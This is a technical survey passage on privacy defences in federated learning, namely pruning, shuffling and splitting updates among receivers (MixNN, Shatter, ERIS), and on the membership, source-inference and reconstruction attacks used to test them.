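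The measured effect is accordingly modest. Bai and colleagues describe a test in which two parties trained a text classifier together and shared only 10% of their updates. The AUC of a membership inference attack, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, fell from 0.93 to 0.84, where 0.5 is random guessing. They report better results for pruning the global model itself, with a model that kept fewer than 5% of its original weights performing about as well as the full one and resisting membership inference better.

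Pruning can also raise the risk. A heavily pruned model often needs retraining to regain its accuracy, and Bai and colleagues warn that the model may memorise the records it sees again. Yuan and Zhang (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning*, treat attacks on pruned networks as a separate problem with its own defences. A client that prunes its update once and never retrains avoids this particular risk, but clients that use PruneFL or a similar method train a pruned model on the same records for thousands of rounds.

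Clients can instead choose what to withhold by how much it reveals about membership. MemDefense (2024) looks for parameters that matter little for classification but carry a strong membership signal. According to *FISGuard* (2026), targeted methods of this kind balance privacy and accuracy better than random noise in many cases, but offer limited protection against stronger adaptive attacks. Clients can also withhold the sizes of all the entries and send only their signs. In the running example, the client would send four minus signs, which reveal nothing about the differences between the pixels. Bai and colleagues report that this was effective against membership inference and reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

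Newer attacks need less of the update. *FISGuard* describes ProjRes, an attack on federated language models that infers membership from a single round of gradients. It is named for projection residuals, which presumably measure how much of a record's internal representation lies outside the directions that the gradient spans. In a fully connected layer, the training inputs determine these directions, so a record used in training has no residual.

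In the running example, the weight gradient (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20) is a multiple of the client's record (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), so that record's residual is zero. The record (0.6, 0.1, 0.7), which the client did not use, has a residual of 82% of its length. If the client withheld the gradient entry smallest in magnitude, the residuals would rise to 19% for the client's record and 89% for the other. The attacker could still tell them apart easily.

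## Shuffling whole messages to hide who sent them

When a membership test succeeds against a noisy, pruned or perturbed update, the server learns which client holds the record, because it knows who sent the update. The shuffle model hides the sender from the server. Each client first randomises its message, usually with enough noise for a local differential privacy guarantee, then sends it to a shuffler, a party between the clients and the server. The shuffler collects a round's messages, removes the senders' names and passes the messages to the server in random order.

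The server needs only the average, so training works as before. Clients typically encrypt their messages so that only the server can decrypt them. The shuffler can then link each message to its sender but cannot read it, and the server decrypts the messages without receiving the senders' identities.

### Why a crowd strengthens the guarantee

Noisy messages from different clients can look alike, so each client's message helps to hide the others'. *Hiding Among the Clones* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2020) builds a proof on this idea. Suppose the server knows every client's record except the target's, which is either x or x′. If every client randomises with local guarantee $\varepsilon_0$ and no delta, any other client sends each possible message with at least $e^{-\varepsilon_0}$ times the target's probability of sending it. So with probability $e^{-\varepsilon_0}$, another client's message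 can be treated as a clone, drawn as the target would draw it. Each clone is equally likely to imitate x or x′.

With 10,000 clients and $\varepsilon_0 = 1$, the other clients produce about 3,680 clones, roughly 1,840 of each kind. The target's own message adds one to one of these counts. But the split between the two kinds varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 30, so the server can hardly notice the extra message. Feldman and colleagues also use the fact that the target's messages under x and x′ are themselves similar. They prove that the shuffled set satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy with

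$$\varepsilon \le \ln(1 + ab), \qquad a = \frac{e^{\varepsilon_0}-1}{e^{\varepsilon_0}+1}, \qquad b = 8\sqrt{\frac{e^{\varepsilon_0}\ln(4/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{8e^{\varepsilon_0}}{n}$$

as long as $\varepsilon_0 \le \ln\frac{n}{16\ln(2/\delta)}$.

For $\varepsilon_0 = 1$, 10,000 clients and a delta of one in a million, $a$ is 0.462, and the two terms of $b$ are 0.514 and 0.002. The result is ln(1 + 0.462 × 0.516), or 0.21. Without the shuffler, clients using Laplace noise, whose scale is proportional to 1/epsilon, would need almost five times as much of it to reach the same figure. At the same delta, the bound gives these values in other cases:

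| Clients | Local epsilon 1 | Local epsilon 2 | Local epsilon 3 | Local epsilon 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | does not apply | does not apply | does not apply | does not apply |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | does not apply | does not apply | does not apply |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.82 | does not apply |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

These figures are for one round. After 100 rounds with an epsilon of 0.21 each, the standard rule for combining guarantees gives a total of about 16, compared with 100 for the local guarantees alone.

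### Small crowds

With a delta of one in a million, the condition requires at least $232\,e^{\varepsilon_0}$ clients, which is 632 at a local epsilon of 1 and more than 232 however strong the local noise is. The theorem therefore does not apply to a network of ten or fifty hospitals.

A better proof would not help ten hospitals much. At a local epsilon of 1, the other nine produce about three clones on average, but there is a 1.6% chance that they produce none. Only its own noise then hides the target's message, and a delta of one in a million is too small to allow for an event that common. The chance of no clones falls below one in a million only with 32 or more clients. Feldman and colleagues report numerical evidence that shuffling gives no amplification once $\ln(1/\delta)$ is of the same order as $n e^{-\varepsilon_0}$.

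Gaussian noise gives each client a local guarantee with its own delta, and shuffling n clients' messages adds up roughly n of these deltas. A final delta of one in a million with 10,000 clients would require each client's delta to be around $10^{-10}$, whereas the SoteriaFL experiments used $10^{-3}$. The shuffle theorem also requires all clients to randomise in the same way. SoteriaFL clients stop doing so after the first round, because each subtracts its own reference before compressing. Shuffling may still help them, but this theorem does not quantify the benefit.

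Feldman and colleagues provide a program that computes tighter bounds than the formula. *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2025) connects the clone argument with an older one, the privacy blanket, in which a share of the messages is noise unrelated to anyone's data and hides the rest.

### Three federated algorithms

Three groups applied this idea to federated learning at about the same time, and each shuffles something different. Girgis, Data and colleagues (2021), in *Shuffled Model of Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, have clients send one sampled coordinate per record. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *FLAME*, begin with whole vectors and then move to samples of coordinates. Sun, Qian and Chen (2020), in *LDP-FL*, have clients send every parameter as a separate message. All three tested on MNIST:

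| Method | What is permuted | Clients | Reported epsilon | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girgis and colleagues | One noisy coordinate per sampled record | 60,000 | 5 in total | 22 points |
| Girgis and colleagues | One noisy coordinate per sampled record | 60,000 | 10 in total | 11 points |
| FLAME, best version | Groups of noisy coordinates, with decoys | 1,000 | 2.35 per epoch, for two epochs | 1.5% |
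| LDP-FL | Single noisy parameters | 100 | 1 per parameter | 1.0% |

The epsilons in the table measure different things, so the accuracies do not rank the methods.

In each step of the scheme by Girgis and colleagues, the shuffler picks a random set of clients, and each computes the gradient of a randomly chosen record and clips it. Suppose the client in the running example, whose gradient is (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20, −0.40), limits each entry to 0.5 and uses a local epsilon of 1. It picks one of the four positions at random, say the second, and sends −4.33 for it with probability 0.67 and +4.33 otherwise. Over many such random choices, the messages average to −0.36 in that position, so the server's estimate is correct on average. A single message reveals only one position and a sign that may be wrong.

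The message is also only 15 bits long for Girgis and colleagues' network of 13,170 parameters, compared with 421,440 bits for the full gradient. They prove that, for convex losses, this compression does not worsen the trade-off between privacy and accuracy, and that the method matches the best possible private training on a trusted server.

Neural networks do not have convex losses, and on MNIST the method fell well short of the 98% accuracy at epsilon 3 that other researchers had reached with a trusted server. Each step used 10,000 messages for 13,170 parameters, so nearly half the parameters received no message. Girgis and colleagues expected to improve the epsilon by using Rényi differential privacy, which gives a tighter bound on the total privacy loss over many steps. *Renyi Differential Privacy of the Subsampled Shuffle Model in Distributed Learning* (2021) takes up that analysis.

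In FLAME, Liu and colleagues start from a protocol in which each client adds noise to its whole update and the shuffler permutes the updates. The client has to divide its local epsilon among all the coordinates, so a total epsilon of 78.5 over 7,850 coordinates gives each one 0.01. Laplace noise at that level has a scale of 100, while the values lie between 0 and 1. Averaging over 1,000 clients still leaves an error of about 4.5.

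In the improved version, each client sends only 157 random coordinates, so it can use an epsilon of 0.5 for each. The random choice adds protection because the server does not know which coordinates a client sent. But the coordinates now receive different numbers of values, which breaks the proof, so the shuffler adds dummy values until every coordinate has the same number. This lowers the epsilon for one epoch from 0.91 to 0.24 and raises accuracy by 4%.

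Accuracy rises by a further 55.5% in the best version, where each client sends its largest coordinates instead of random ones. The shuffler can see the positions of these coordinates, which reveal information about the client's data, as in the pruning example, where the largest entries pointed to the brightest pixel. So each client hides every group of real coordinates among 15 groups of decoys. Any position the shuffler sees then has a 1 in 16 chance of being among the client's largest, compared with 1 in 50 for a blind guess. The decoys make the upload 16 times as large.

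Liu and colleagues report the same epsilon of 0.24 for this version, which looks too low. Random sampling protects a client because the server can't know which coordinates the client sent. But a client's largest coordinates follow from its data, and differential privacy assumes an attacker who can compare two known candidates for that data. Without counting the privacy gained from sampling, Liu and colleagues put the epsilon at 20.53, and at that level a trusted server that adds the noise itself trains a more accurate model.

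In LDP-FL, each client replaces every trained weight with one of two values, chosen at random so that the average stays correct. It then sends each weight separately, labelled with its position in the model. In place of a shuffler, clients wait a random time before sending each weight and hide their addresses with a proxy, a virtual private network or the anonymity network Tor. The two possible values are set for each layer according to how widely its weights vary, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 14% to 60% at an epsilon of 10 per weight.

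Sun and colleagues argue that a guarantee for each weight is enough because the server cannot tell which weights came from the same client. If it could, they calculate, epsilon would be multiplied by the number of weights and the number of rounds. But the server can add up evidence across weights without linking messages. Suppose 100 clients train a model of 10,000 weights at epsilon 1, and the server wants to know which of two datasets one client holds. In the worst case, the choice of dataset moves every one of that client's weights from one end of its allowed range to the other. For each weight, this shifts the expected number of high values by 0.46, which is too small to detect against a chance variation of about 5. Added up over all 10,000 weights, the shift is about nine times the chance variation, and the server can tell the datasets apart with near certainty.

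FLAME's analysis does add up over the coordinates, which is why it can spend only 0.01 on each when clients send them all.

### What a shuffled gradient still gives up

Shuffling adds no privacy to a message that the client did not randomise. Suppose 10,000 clients send plain gradients and one of them is (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20, −0.40). The server finds these four numbers in the unlabelled set, divides the first three by the last and gets the image (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), though not the sender's name. The clone argument does not protect this client, because no other client would have sent those numbers.

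Even without the network address, the recovered data may also identify its owner, for example if it is a photograph of a face or a signed message.

### Source inference and relinking

In a source inference attack, the server has a record and tries to find out which client trained on it. This can be more harmful than membership inference. *Protection against Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning using Unary Encoding* (Athanasiou, Jung and Palamidessi, 2024) gives the example of hospitals that train a model together. Learning that a patient's record is somewhere in the data reveals little, but learning that it came from a hospital that treats mostly COVID-19 patients suggests a diagnosis.

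Shuffling should make this attack harder, but the server can often tell from an update's contents who sent it. Clients hold different kinds of data, so their updates differ, and a server that knows roughly what data each client holds can match updates to clients. *Protection against Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Athanasiou, Jung and Palamidessi, 2026) confirmed in experiments on several models and datasets that standard shuffling fails to prevent source inference. People whose data make them outliers are the most exposed, according to *FinP*, which proposes a way to spread the risk more evenly.

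The server can also recognise a client from round to round without knowing its name. Riya, Kotevska and Sun (2026), in *IntraShuffler*, tested this where clients choose their own epsilon and the server gives more weight to less noisy updates. The server therefore has to know each update's epsilon, even after shuffling. Their attack has three steps:

1. The server trains a neural network to remove noise. It knows the clipping limit and the noise level, so it can make its own pairs of clean and noisy gradients for training.
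2. It compares the cleaned updates from different rounds and links those that point in the most similar directions.
3. It passes the cleaned updates to another model, trained on public or historical data, which guesses what kind of data the client holds.

Riya and colleagues simulated 200 clients, 20 of them active in each round, with epsilons between 0.5 and 8 per round. Removing the noise raised the share of correctly linked updates from 18% to 76%. In the electricity datasets, where each client is a household, the attacker could tell homes that use power by day from those that use it by night. Across all clients, the attacker's guesses about their data were 78% accurate without a shuffler and 69% with one.

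The attack was most accurate against the least private clients. For clients with an epsilon above 4, its accuracy was 81% without shuffling and 72% with it, compared with 41% and 38% for clients with an epsilon of 1 or below. Shuffling was bound to help little here, because the theorem of Feldman and colleagues does not apply at any epsilon with 20 clients in a round, and clients that add different amounts of noise do not hide each other well.

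### Shuffling each parameter separately

A shuffler can also permute the values of each parameter independently across clients. The server then receives complete lists of numbers, but each list mixes values from several clients. The sum and average in every position stay the same. IntraShuffler does this within groups of clients that have the same or similar epsilons, which lets the server keep its weighting.

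In the simulations, this lowered the accuracy of guesses about the data from 69% to 33%. The accuracy stayed between 32% and 36% at every epsilon tested, which Riya and colleagues describe as near random. In a forecasting task, the trained model's error hardly changed, at 0.424 compared with 0.423 for shuffling whole updates. Grouping was necessary for accuracy, since the error rose from 0.393 to 0.518 in another test when the shuffler mixed all clients together.

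IntraShuffler's protection also depends on how many clients are in each group. With 20 active clients and five possible epsilons, a group has four members on average before the shuffler merges small groups. Merging makes groups larger but mixes updates with different noise levels. If every client chose a different epsilon and the shuffler did not merge groups, each client would be alone in its group and shuffling would not hide who sent each update.

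Riya and colleagues argue that an attacker could not reassemble the updates. With four clients and 10,000 parameters, there are about $10^{6021}$ ways to pick one value for each position. But an attacker would not need to try them all, because they can test a few positions at a time.

Suppose a second client joins the running example with the record (0.6, 0.1, 0.7) and the gradient (−0.06, −0.01, −0.07, −0.10). After shuffling, the server has two values for each position and eight ways to sort them into two updates. Because it knows that pixels lie between 0 and 1, it can tell that −0.36 and −0.20 belong with −0.40, since dividing them by −0.10 gives 3.6 and 2. Only the first pixel remains uncertain. The images are either the correct pair, (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.7), or a nearly correct pair, (0.15, 0.9, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.7).

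According to Riya and colleagues, the 2026 attack by Athanasiou and colleagues can recombine the shuffled parameters of a model's last layer if clients add no noise. The attacker has to know how the target client's data are distributed to recognise a correct combination. Clients in IntraShuffler add noise, which makes this check less reliable.

In the defence of Athanasiou and colleagues, clients split each parameter into single bits, which leaves the server nothing to recombine. In the 2024 version, a client turns a value between −1 and 1 into r bits, and the share of ones rises linearly from none at −1 to all at 1. With r = 10, one client's value of −0.36 becomes three ones, plus a fourth with probability 0.2. A second client's value of −0.01 becomes four ones, plus a fifth with probability 0.95. The shuffler then passes on 20 bits, typically with 8 ones among them. From these the server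 estimates the average as about −0.2, when the true figure is −0.185, and it learns nothing more about either value.

Athanasiou and colleagues tested this with ten clients on MNIST, using 1,000 bits for the first three decimal places of each parameter and a one-bit code for the rest. Source inference succeeded 44.5% of the time without a defence and 14.7% with shuffling, compared with 10% for guessing. Model accuracy fell from 98.8% to 98.1%. But to send the model's 421,642 parameters, each client uploads about 53 megabytes per round instead of 1.7.

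The 2026 version reduces source inference to random guessing. According to Papernotes, a site that summarises research papers, it adds a residue number system, which represents a number by its remainders after division by several small numbers. This can save many bits. For example, a whole number up to 104 takes 104 bits in the simple code, but its remainders after division by 3, 5 and 7 identify it and take only 12.

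A server that sees only shuffled bits learns about as much as it would with secure aggregation, so clients still need noise to limit what the sum reveals.

### Trust in the shuffler

If the shuffler reveals to the server who sent each message, only the local privacy guarantee remains. In the experiment by Girgis and colleagues, each record had a local epsilon of 2 per epoch, which adds up to 160 over 80 epochs. In FLAME, the local epsilon was 78.5 for a single epoch. Neither guarantee usefully limits an attacker, so these clients depend almost entirely on the shuffler's honesty. Clients that choose a stronger local guarantee are safer if the shuffler fails, but the trained model is less accurate.

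Operators can reduce this dependence. Athanasiou and colleagues point out that shuffling is a simple operation. A chain of independent relays can shuffle the messages so that no single relay knows the whole order, or the clients can use cryptographic protocols or trusted hardware. LDP-FL uses random delays instead of a shuffler, but it relies on the anonymity network and on clients sending at unpredictable times.

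Shuffling also depends on honest clients. If the server controls most of them, it can remove their messages from the set, leaving the remaining clients hidden only among themselves. A server that sends each client a slightly different model could also recognise the replies from their contents. FLAME makes this harder because its shuffler distributes the global model. Chen, Xu and colleagues, in *Where Does This Data Come From?*, study source inference by a server that actively manipulates training, whereas the guarantees of Riya and colleagues assume a server that follows the protocol.

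## Splitting an update among several receivers: MixNN, Shatter and ERIS

Shuffling whole updates hides who sent them, but the server still receives each client's numbers together. MixNN, Shatter and ERIS split the updates so that no receiver gets a client's update in one piece. None of them adds noise, and their designers report no loss of accuracy. Their protection depends on the assumption that part of an update reveals little about the records used to compute it.

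### MixNN: swapping layers between clients

*MIXNN* (Boutet, Aalmoes and colleagues, 2021) places a proxy between the clients and the server. The proxy runs in an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area of a processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. Clients encrypt their updates so that only the enclave can decrypt them. The proxy cuts each update into layers and keeps one list per layer. Once the lists are full, the proxy responds to each new update by drawing one entry at random from every list, joining these layers into an artificial update and sending it to the server. It then puts the new client's layers in the gaps.

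The server might receive a first layer from one hospital and a second layer from another. The average does not change as long as each client's copy of each layer reaches the server exactly once. To guarantee this, the proof requires the proxy to wait for all the clients before mixing. If the proxy still held some layers when the server computed the average, the average would omit them.

Boutet and colleagues tested MixNN against attribute inference, in which an attacker guesses a trait that the model was not trained to predict, such as gender. In their attack, the server trains one reference model on data from men and another on data from women, then checks which of the two a client's update points towards. A malicious server can strengthen the attack by sending out a model that is equally far from both references. With this stronger version and no defence, the attack reached the following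 accuracy after four or five rounds:

| Dataset | Trait to guess | Attack accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Which of three groups of classes the client prefers | 100% | 33% |
| MobiAct phone motion data | Gender | 94% | 50% |
| MotionSense phone motion data | Gender | 80% | 50% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | Gender | 66% | 50% |

With MixNN, the attack's accuracy was close to random guessing on all four datasets, however much background data the attacker had. Adding Gaussian noise to every weight protected clients less and lowered the model's accuracy by about 10%.

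The attack compares a whole update with the references, so it could hardly succeed in this form against a mixed update, which does not belong to any one client. A server that knew about the mixing could compare one layer at a time and then try to work out which layers came from the same client, much as *Fingerprint Attack* (2023) proposes to link shuffled updates back to clients. Boutet and colleagues did not run such an attack. They counted how many other clients had an update within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 and found at least a few for every client. These close neighbours help to hide which client sent an update but do little to hide its content, because an attacker who picks a neighbour's layer by mistake still gets nearly the right numbers.

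MixNN also leaves each layer whole, so the division attack still recovers an image from a fully connected layer, as it does from a shuffled update, but it doesn't reveal whose image it is.

The proxy was fast, needing 0.19 seconds to take in an update from a small network and 0.03 seconds to mix. But each update occupied 26.9 MB, and the enclave had only 96 MB of usable memory. It can therefore hold only three updates, which allows very little mixing unless the proxy stores encrypted layers outside the enclave.

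*Enhanced Security and Privacy via Fragmented Federated Learning* (2022) has clients exchange random fragments of their updates directly with each other, without the proxy. The probability that u particular parameters all stay in their owner's update is $(1/2)^u$, or about one in a thousand for ten parameters. But the division attack needs only a weight gradient and its bias gradient. Both stay with the owner in a quarter of cases and both move to the other client in another quarter, so the attack still recovers about half of the pixels.

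### Shatter: shards carried by virtual nodes

Biswas and colleagues designed Shatter for training without a server, where clients average their models directly with their neighbours. Each client runs k virtual nodes, which are small processes on remote machines that send and receive on its behalf. A round has six steps:

1. The client trains its model on its own records.
2. It splits the d parameters into k shards of equal size, which Shatter calls chunks. The positions in each shard are random, but all clients use the same split in every round.
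3. It sends one shard to each of its virtual nodes.
4. A coordinator that does not know who owns which virtual node draws a new random network, in which every virtual node has r neighbours.
5. The virtual nodes send their shards to their neighbours and forward the shards they receive to their owners.
6. For each parameter, the client averages the values it received with its own. If it received none, it keeps its own.

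In Shatter, with 100 clients, eight virtual nodes per client and eight neighbours per virtual node, a client receives 64 shards per round, which together contain as many numbers as eight whole models. Splitting barely changes how much of a particular client's model reaches a particular neighbour, which is 8.1% on average without virtual nodes and 7.8% with them. However, the neighbour receives separate eighths of models from dozens of unnamed senders instead of eight complete models from known ones.

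Biswas and colleagues prove that adding virtual nodes lowers both the chance that a neighbour receives a client's whole model and the expected number of parameters it receives. They also bound the mutual information between the parameters a neighbour receives and those it does not. This measures how well the neighbour could guess the missing parameters, but not how much the received ones reveal about training records.

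The bound is also too loose to be useful. It treats the parameters as normally distributed, and its other assumptions imply that it is at least $s^{s/2}$ bits for $s$ received parameters. For ten parameters, that is at least 100,000 bits, but ten 32-bit numbers can hold only 320.

The case for Shatter therefore rests on its experiments. Biswas and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients that held very different mixes of classes. They ran a membership inference attack based on the model's loss and a linkability attack, in which the attacker has every client's training set and tries to tell which client a shard came from. They also used ROG to reconstruct 1,600 ImageNet photographs from the first round of training a smaller network.

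| Measure | No virtual nodes | 16 virtual nodes per client |
|---|---|---|
| Average test accuracy | 51.7% | 55.3% |
| Membership inference, median AUC | 88% | 58% |
| Linkability attack, median success | 36.5% | 2.5% |
| Reconstruction, LPIPS relative to no defence | 1 | 3.1 |

Random guessing would give an AUC of 50% and a linkability success of 1%. With two virtual nodes, the median AUC was still 83%. Reconstructions grew steadily blurrier from four virtual nodes upwards, and at 16 they showed nothing recognisable.

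Biswas and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to better mixing of the models. This requires clients to send all their shards. When they sent only one of eight, accuracy was 16.9 percentage points lower than with no defence.

The membership and linkability attacks need a complete model to compute a loss, so the attacker fills the gaps in a shard with the previous round's average model. With 16 virtual nodes, this average makes up 15/16 of the model under attack, and the loss mostly reflects what all the clients have in common. An attacker could instead compute a suspected record's gradient and compare it with the change in the shard's entries. For a ResNet-18, a shard would still provide about 720,000 entries to compare.

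With eight neighbours, Shatter sends a little over twice as much data as ordinary decentralised training. If each client also runs eight virtual nodes, Shatter sends 17 times as many messages. It also relies on nobody being able to link a virtual node to its owner, so a client that ran its virtual nodes at its own network address would lose this protection.

### ERIS: fixed shards and an exact average

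A Shatter client averages with whichever shards arrive, so clients end up with different models. ERIS, by Fenoglio and colleagues, keeps a single global model and divides the server's work among A aggregators, which are themselves clients. Each aggregator handles a fixed set of positions in the model. Every client sends it the entries at those positions, and the aggregator averages them, updates its section of the model and sends the new section to all clients. The clients then put the sections together.

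Suppose two clients have the gradients (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20, −0.40) and (−0.06, −0.01, −0.07, −0.10). One aggregator averages the first two positions and gets −0.07 and −0.185. The other averages the last two and gets −0.135 and −0.25. Together, these four values are exactly the average that a single server would compute. The same holds for any number of local steps and any distribution of data, so without compression ERIS trains the same model as FedAvg.

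Splitting also removes the bottleneck at the server. For a language model with 1.3 billion parameters and ten clients, Fenoglio and colleagues calculate that exchanging the models takes at least 468 seconds per round with ten aggregators, compared with 5,200 seconds with one server.

Shatter redraws its network every round so that no neighbour can follow one client for long. ERIS instead keeps the assignment of entries to aggregators fixed, because an aggregator given new entries each round would eventually receive them all. However, an ERIS aggregator can identify the sender of each shard and track the same entries of the same client throughout training.

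### The mutual-information bound and its audit

Fenoglio and colleagues bound the mutual information between a client's dataset and all the shards that one aggregator receives from that client. This is the number of bits by which the shards reduce the aggregator's uncertainty about the data:

$$I \le d\,T\,\frac{q}{A}\,C_{\max}$$

Here q is the share of entries that a client keeps if it uses shifted compression, and 1 otherwise. The expected number of entries the aggregator sees is dTq/A. $C_{\max}$ is the largest number of bits that any single entry can reveal, given the entries the aggregator already has.

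The bound requires an honest-but-curious aggregator, a finite $C_{\max}$ that holds for every entry and every round, and positions chosen independently of the data, which rules out top-k selection. It covers only the shards, although each aggregator also receives the whole new model every round. With only two clients, either can recover the other's complete update by subtracting its own contribution from the average, however many shards there are.

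To put a number on $C_{\max}$, Fenoglio and colleagues audited a network with 61,706 parameters on MNIST. At three points in training, they drew 40 client datasets and computed 20 updates for each from random mini-batches of 16 images. They then compared each entry's variance between datasets, $\sigma_b^2$, with its variance between mini-batches from the same dataset, $\sigma_w^2$:

$$\hat C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_w^2}\right)$$

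When the two variances are equal, the entry reveals half a bit. The median over 185,118 estimates was 0.18 bits and the largest was 0.517. With 250 rounds, 50 aggregators and compression that keeps one entry in 251, the bound becomes

$$\frac{61{,}706 \times 250}{50 \times 251} \approx 1{,}229 \text{ entries}, \qquad 1{,}229 \times 0.517 \approx 636 \text{ bits}$$

Each client had 64 images, so this is about 10 bits per image. Most of the reduction comes from compression. Without it, the same calculation gives about 160,000 bits, or 2,500 per image, which is about 40% of the 6,272 bits in an uncompressed MNIST image. Fenoglio and colleagues list a milder compression for their MNIST experiments, which keeps 3.3% of the entries and would give about 5,300 bits in total.

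They stress that 0.517 is only the largest value they observed, so 636 bits is an estimate and not a certified limit. The estimate also doesn't provide differential privacy. Mutual information is an average over possible datasets, so it can be small even when an unusual record is seriously exposed. Even 10 bits per image would be more than enough to reveal whether a client trained on that image, which takes one bit. Clients that want a guarantee for individual records have to add noise.

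The audit also treats the noise in different entries as independent, but the entries of a gradient vary together because they all come from the same mini-batch. Suppose an aggregator in the running example holds the third weight gradient, −0.20, and the bias gradient, −0.40. Dividing the first by the second gives the third pixel, 0.5, exactly. If the error signal is −0.3 in a later round, the two entries become −0.15 and −0.30. Each entry on its own looks noisy, but their ratio is 0.5 every time. The theorem's definition of $C_{\max}$ accounts for the entries already seen, so $C_{\max}$ would include this leak and be far above half a bit, but an audit that examines each entry separately cannot detect it.

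### Aggregators that collude or fail

If several ERIS aggregators pool their shards, the bound grows in proportion to their number. If 10 of 50 aggregators colluded, it would rise from 636 bits to about 6,400. In experiments, membership inference accuracy rose gradually as more clients colluded, but it stayed below the accuracy against FedAvg even when half the clients colluded.

Fenoglio and colleagues suggest using more aggregators to offset the expected collusion. But the aggregators are clients, and the main experiments already made every client an aggregator. For example, ten hospitals can have at most ten shards, so two that cooperate see a fifth of every other hospital's update. Running secure aggregation within each shard would limit colluders to sums over all clients, but would require more computation and communication.

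Biswas and colleagues assume that nobody colludes in Shatter. They note that a group of colluding clients is equivalent to one client receiving larger shards, and that a client loses its protection if everyone else colludes against it. They also assume that the network verifies every member's identity. Otherwise, one attacker could join many times and collect shards under each name.

In simulations, ERIS's final accuracy hardly changed when up to 70% of the aggregators were offline in each round, or when up to half of the links between clients and aggregators were broken, though training took longer. The sections of the model that missed updates caught up in later rounds, because a different random set of aggregators failed each time. But if an aggregator leaves for good, its section gets no updates until a replacement takes over. If the replacement is an existing aggregator, it then sees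 two shards of every update.

### How much a small part reveals

The one-pixel example extends to whole images. Suppose, as in the random pruning example, that the model begins with a fully connected layer with 100 active outputs, and that a client trains on a single image of 784 pixels, none of them black. With 50 aggregators and randomly scattered shards, each aggregator receives 2% of the entries, or about 16 pixels from each row of the weight gradient. About 87% of the pixels appear in at least one row. Because the rows overlap, the aggregator can chain the ratios together and recover nearly all of those pixels, except for their overall brightness. It also has an 87% chance of receiving at least one of the bias gradients, which usually lets it recover the brightness as well.

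Larger batches and deeper layers hinder the aggregator as they hinder any division attack. If the two records from the earlier example were in one client's batch, the aggregator's quotient would be 0.54, a mixture of the two records, instead of 0.5. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) presents an attack on such mixtures that uses several fully connected layers at once. In deeper layers the quotients are features instead of pixels, and *ARES* (2026) attempts to reconstruct the image from the features of a single layer.

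Fenoglio and colleagues tested reconstruction from parts of a single image's gradient, using ROG and GGL. GGL searches only among images that a pre-trained generator can produce, and takes the defence into account. As before, a higher LPIPS means more privacy:

| What the attacker sees | LPIPS with ROG, CIFAR-10 | LPIPS with GGL, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| The whole gradient | 0.193 | 0.666 |
| Half (two aggregators) | 0.458 | 0.665 |
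| A quarter | 0.514 | 0.675 |
| An eighth | 0.546 | 0.678 |
| Random numbers | 0.572 | 0.812 |

Splitting hindered ROG considerably. It made almost no difference to GGL, which produced equally poor images from the whole gradient and from half of it. The older attack DLG failed when just 10% of the entries were missing. That is suspiciously early, and the attack may have treated the missing entries as zeros, a mistake that also made early attacks on pruned models look weak.

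Text leaks from much smaller parts. Li, Xu and Dras (2024), in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, attacked BERT, a language model with about 109 million parameters, using the gradient of only one component at a time. They adapted LAMP, an attack that matches gradients and uses a language model to put the recovered words in a plausible order. They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share and is 100 for identical texts. On short sentences from CoLA, a grammar dataset, the scores were:

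| Gradient the attacker sees | Share of the parameters | One sentence | Batch of two | Batch of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 100% | 80.0 | 58.9 | 43.8 |
| First transformer layer | 6.5% | 58.7 | 48.6 | 38.9 |
| One query matrix in that layer | 0.54% | 65.0 | 40.7 | 35.9 |

The query matrix helps determine the attention weights between words. Middle layers leaked more than the first, and for single sentences the attacker recovered about as much from some of their matrices as from the whole gradient. The attacker recovered words better than their order. With the first layer's query matrix, the score for matching pairs of adjacent words was 27, compared with 58 for the whole model. Each figure is an average over only ten batches, so small differences mean little.

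These results are most worrying for MixNN, because its server receives every layer whole. An ERIS aggregator that receives a fiftieth of the update has nearly four times as many values as a query matrix, and when Shatter uses 16 virtual nodes, each shard is about the size of one transformer layer. ERIS and Shatter can scatter a shard's entries over the whole model, whereas Li, Xu and Dras attacked intact components. But gradient matching can in principle use any positions the attacker holds, so scattering alone may not stop it.

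Li, Xu and Dras also report that noise hardly hindered their attack. Using the gradients of all the transformer layers, it scored a ROUGE-L of 65.9 on movie reviews with almost no noise and 70.5 at an epsilon of 1.87. This is hard to believe, because they clipped gradients to length 1, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of those layers' 85 million entries has a length of about 4,600. The gradients they attacked probably did not contain the noise used to calculate epsilon.

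An honest-but-curious server can use *DAGER* (2024) to recover large batches of text exactly. According to Li, Xu and Dras, the attack needs only the gradients of the first two self-attention layers. The first layer's gradient spans a space that contains the embeddings (the vectors that represent words) of the client's text, so the attacker checks every word in the vocabulary against it. The second layer's gradient then confirms which sequences of words the client used. With MixNN, the two gradients may come from different clients, but the server could try each second-layer gradient it received. The one that fits would reveal the text and show that the two layers came from the same client.

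Scattering the entries obstructs this kind of exact recovery. A query matrix in BERT has 768 rows and 768 columns, so a random fiftieth of its gradient contains about 11,800 numbers. For a text of t tokens (words or pieces of words), the gradient has about 1,536t independent numbers, so even in the best case the attacker could complete the matrix only for texts of at most seven tokens. A shard made of whole rows or whole layers would not give this protection.

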